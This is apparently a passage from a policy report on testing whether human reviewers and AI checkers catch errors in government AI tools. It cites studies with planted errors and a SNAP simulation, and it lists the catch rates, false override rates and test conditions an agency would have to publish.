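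Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught. One of the improvements is to let reviewers choose the most interesting cases. This will make them happier, but the office will no longer be able to tell from their findings how often the tool goes wrong. It could let them choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

### A separate AI checker

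Software can also look for errors before a person does. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

AI reviewers need to check the source material as much as people do. An AI can spot a missing fact more easily when it compares a summary with the original letter. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts based on companies' financial statements, and could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted defects without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

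Buyers would also need to test the particular product, because the detection rates in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* ranged from under 5% to over 80%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in an office where people have to investigate each one.

The checker creates a new temptation to skip whatever it does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for America's main food benefit. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their payment accuracy targets by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met them by also carrying out ordinary reviews. Ordinary reviews still raised the number from 21 to 27 when the AI flagged every error it could detect, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they support using an AI checker alongside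 ordinary review rather than in place of it.

### What an agency would have to publish

The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", in which organisations plan for how their overseers might fail. Organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate those who supervise it, and publish the results of tests on human oversight.

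To show that its reviewers catch errors, an agency would need to publish:

- the tool's error rate on a random sample of live cases that specialists have checked against the source material, with omissions counted separately;
- the reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, along with the number of test cases and how the agency chose the errors;
- the caseload and time per case during the test, compared with those in normal service;
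- the results of officials who did the same cases without the tool;
- separate results for the groups that the tool is most likely to treat badly.

Suppose an agency tests reviewers on 200 wrong outputs and 1,000 correct ones, mixed into a much larger caseload so that errors remain rare. The reviewers correct 140 of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 20 of the correct ones. The catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the false override rate is 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Under the formula for the error rate after review, these reviewers would clearly reduce errors if the tool were wrong 9% of the time and clearly add errors if it were wrong 1% of the time. At 3%, the agency would need a larger test to tell whether review helps.

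The agency can do all of this without revealing anyone's file or explaining how its fraud controls work. The hardest part may be political. A department that publishes a catch rate of 70% is admitting that its officials miss three errors in ten, and a minister would find it easier to keep saying that a person checks everything.

In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. The US memorandum M-25-21 now requires realistic testing of high-impact systems, but an agency can still test the software without the human reviewers. The British evaluations of the asylum summaries, CAT and Consult do not include a proper measure of the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, though some other agency may publish one.
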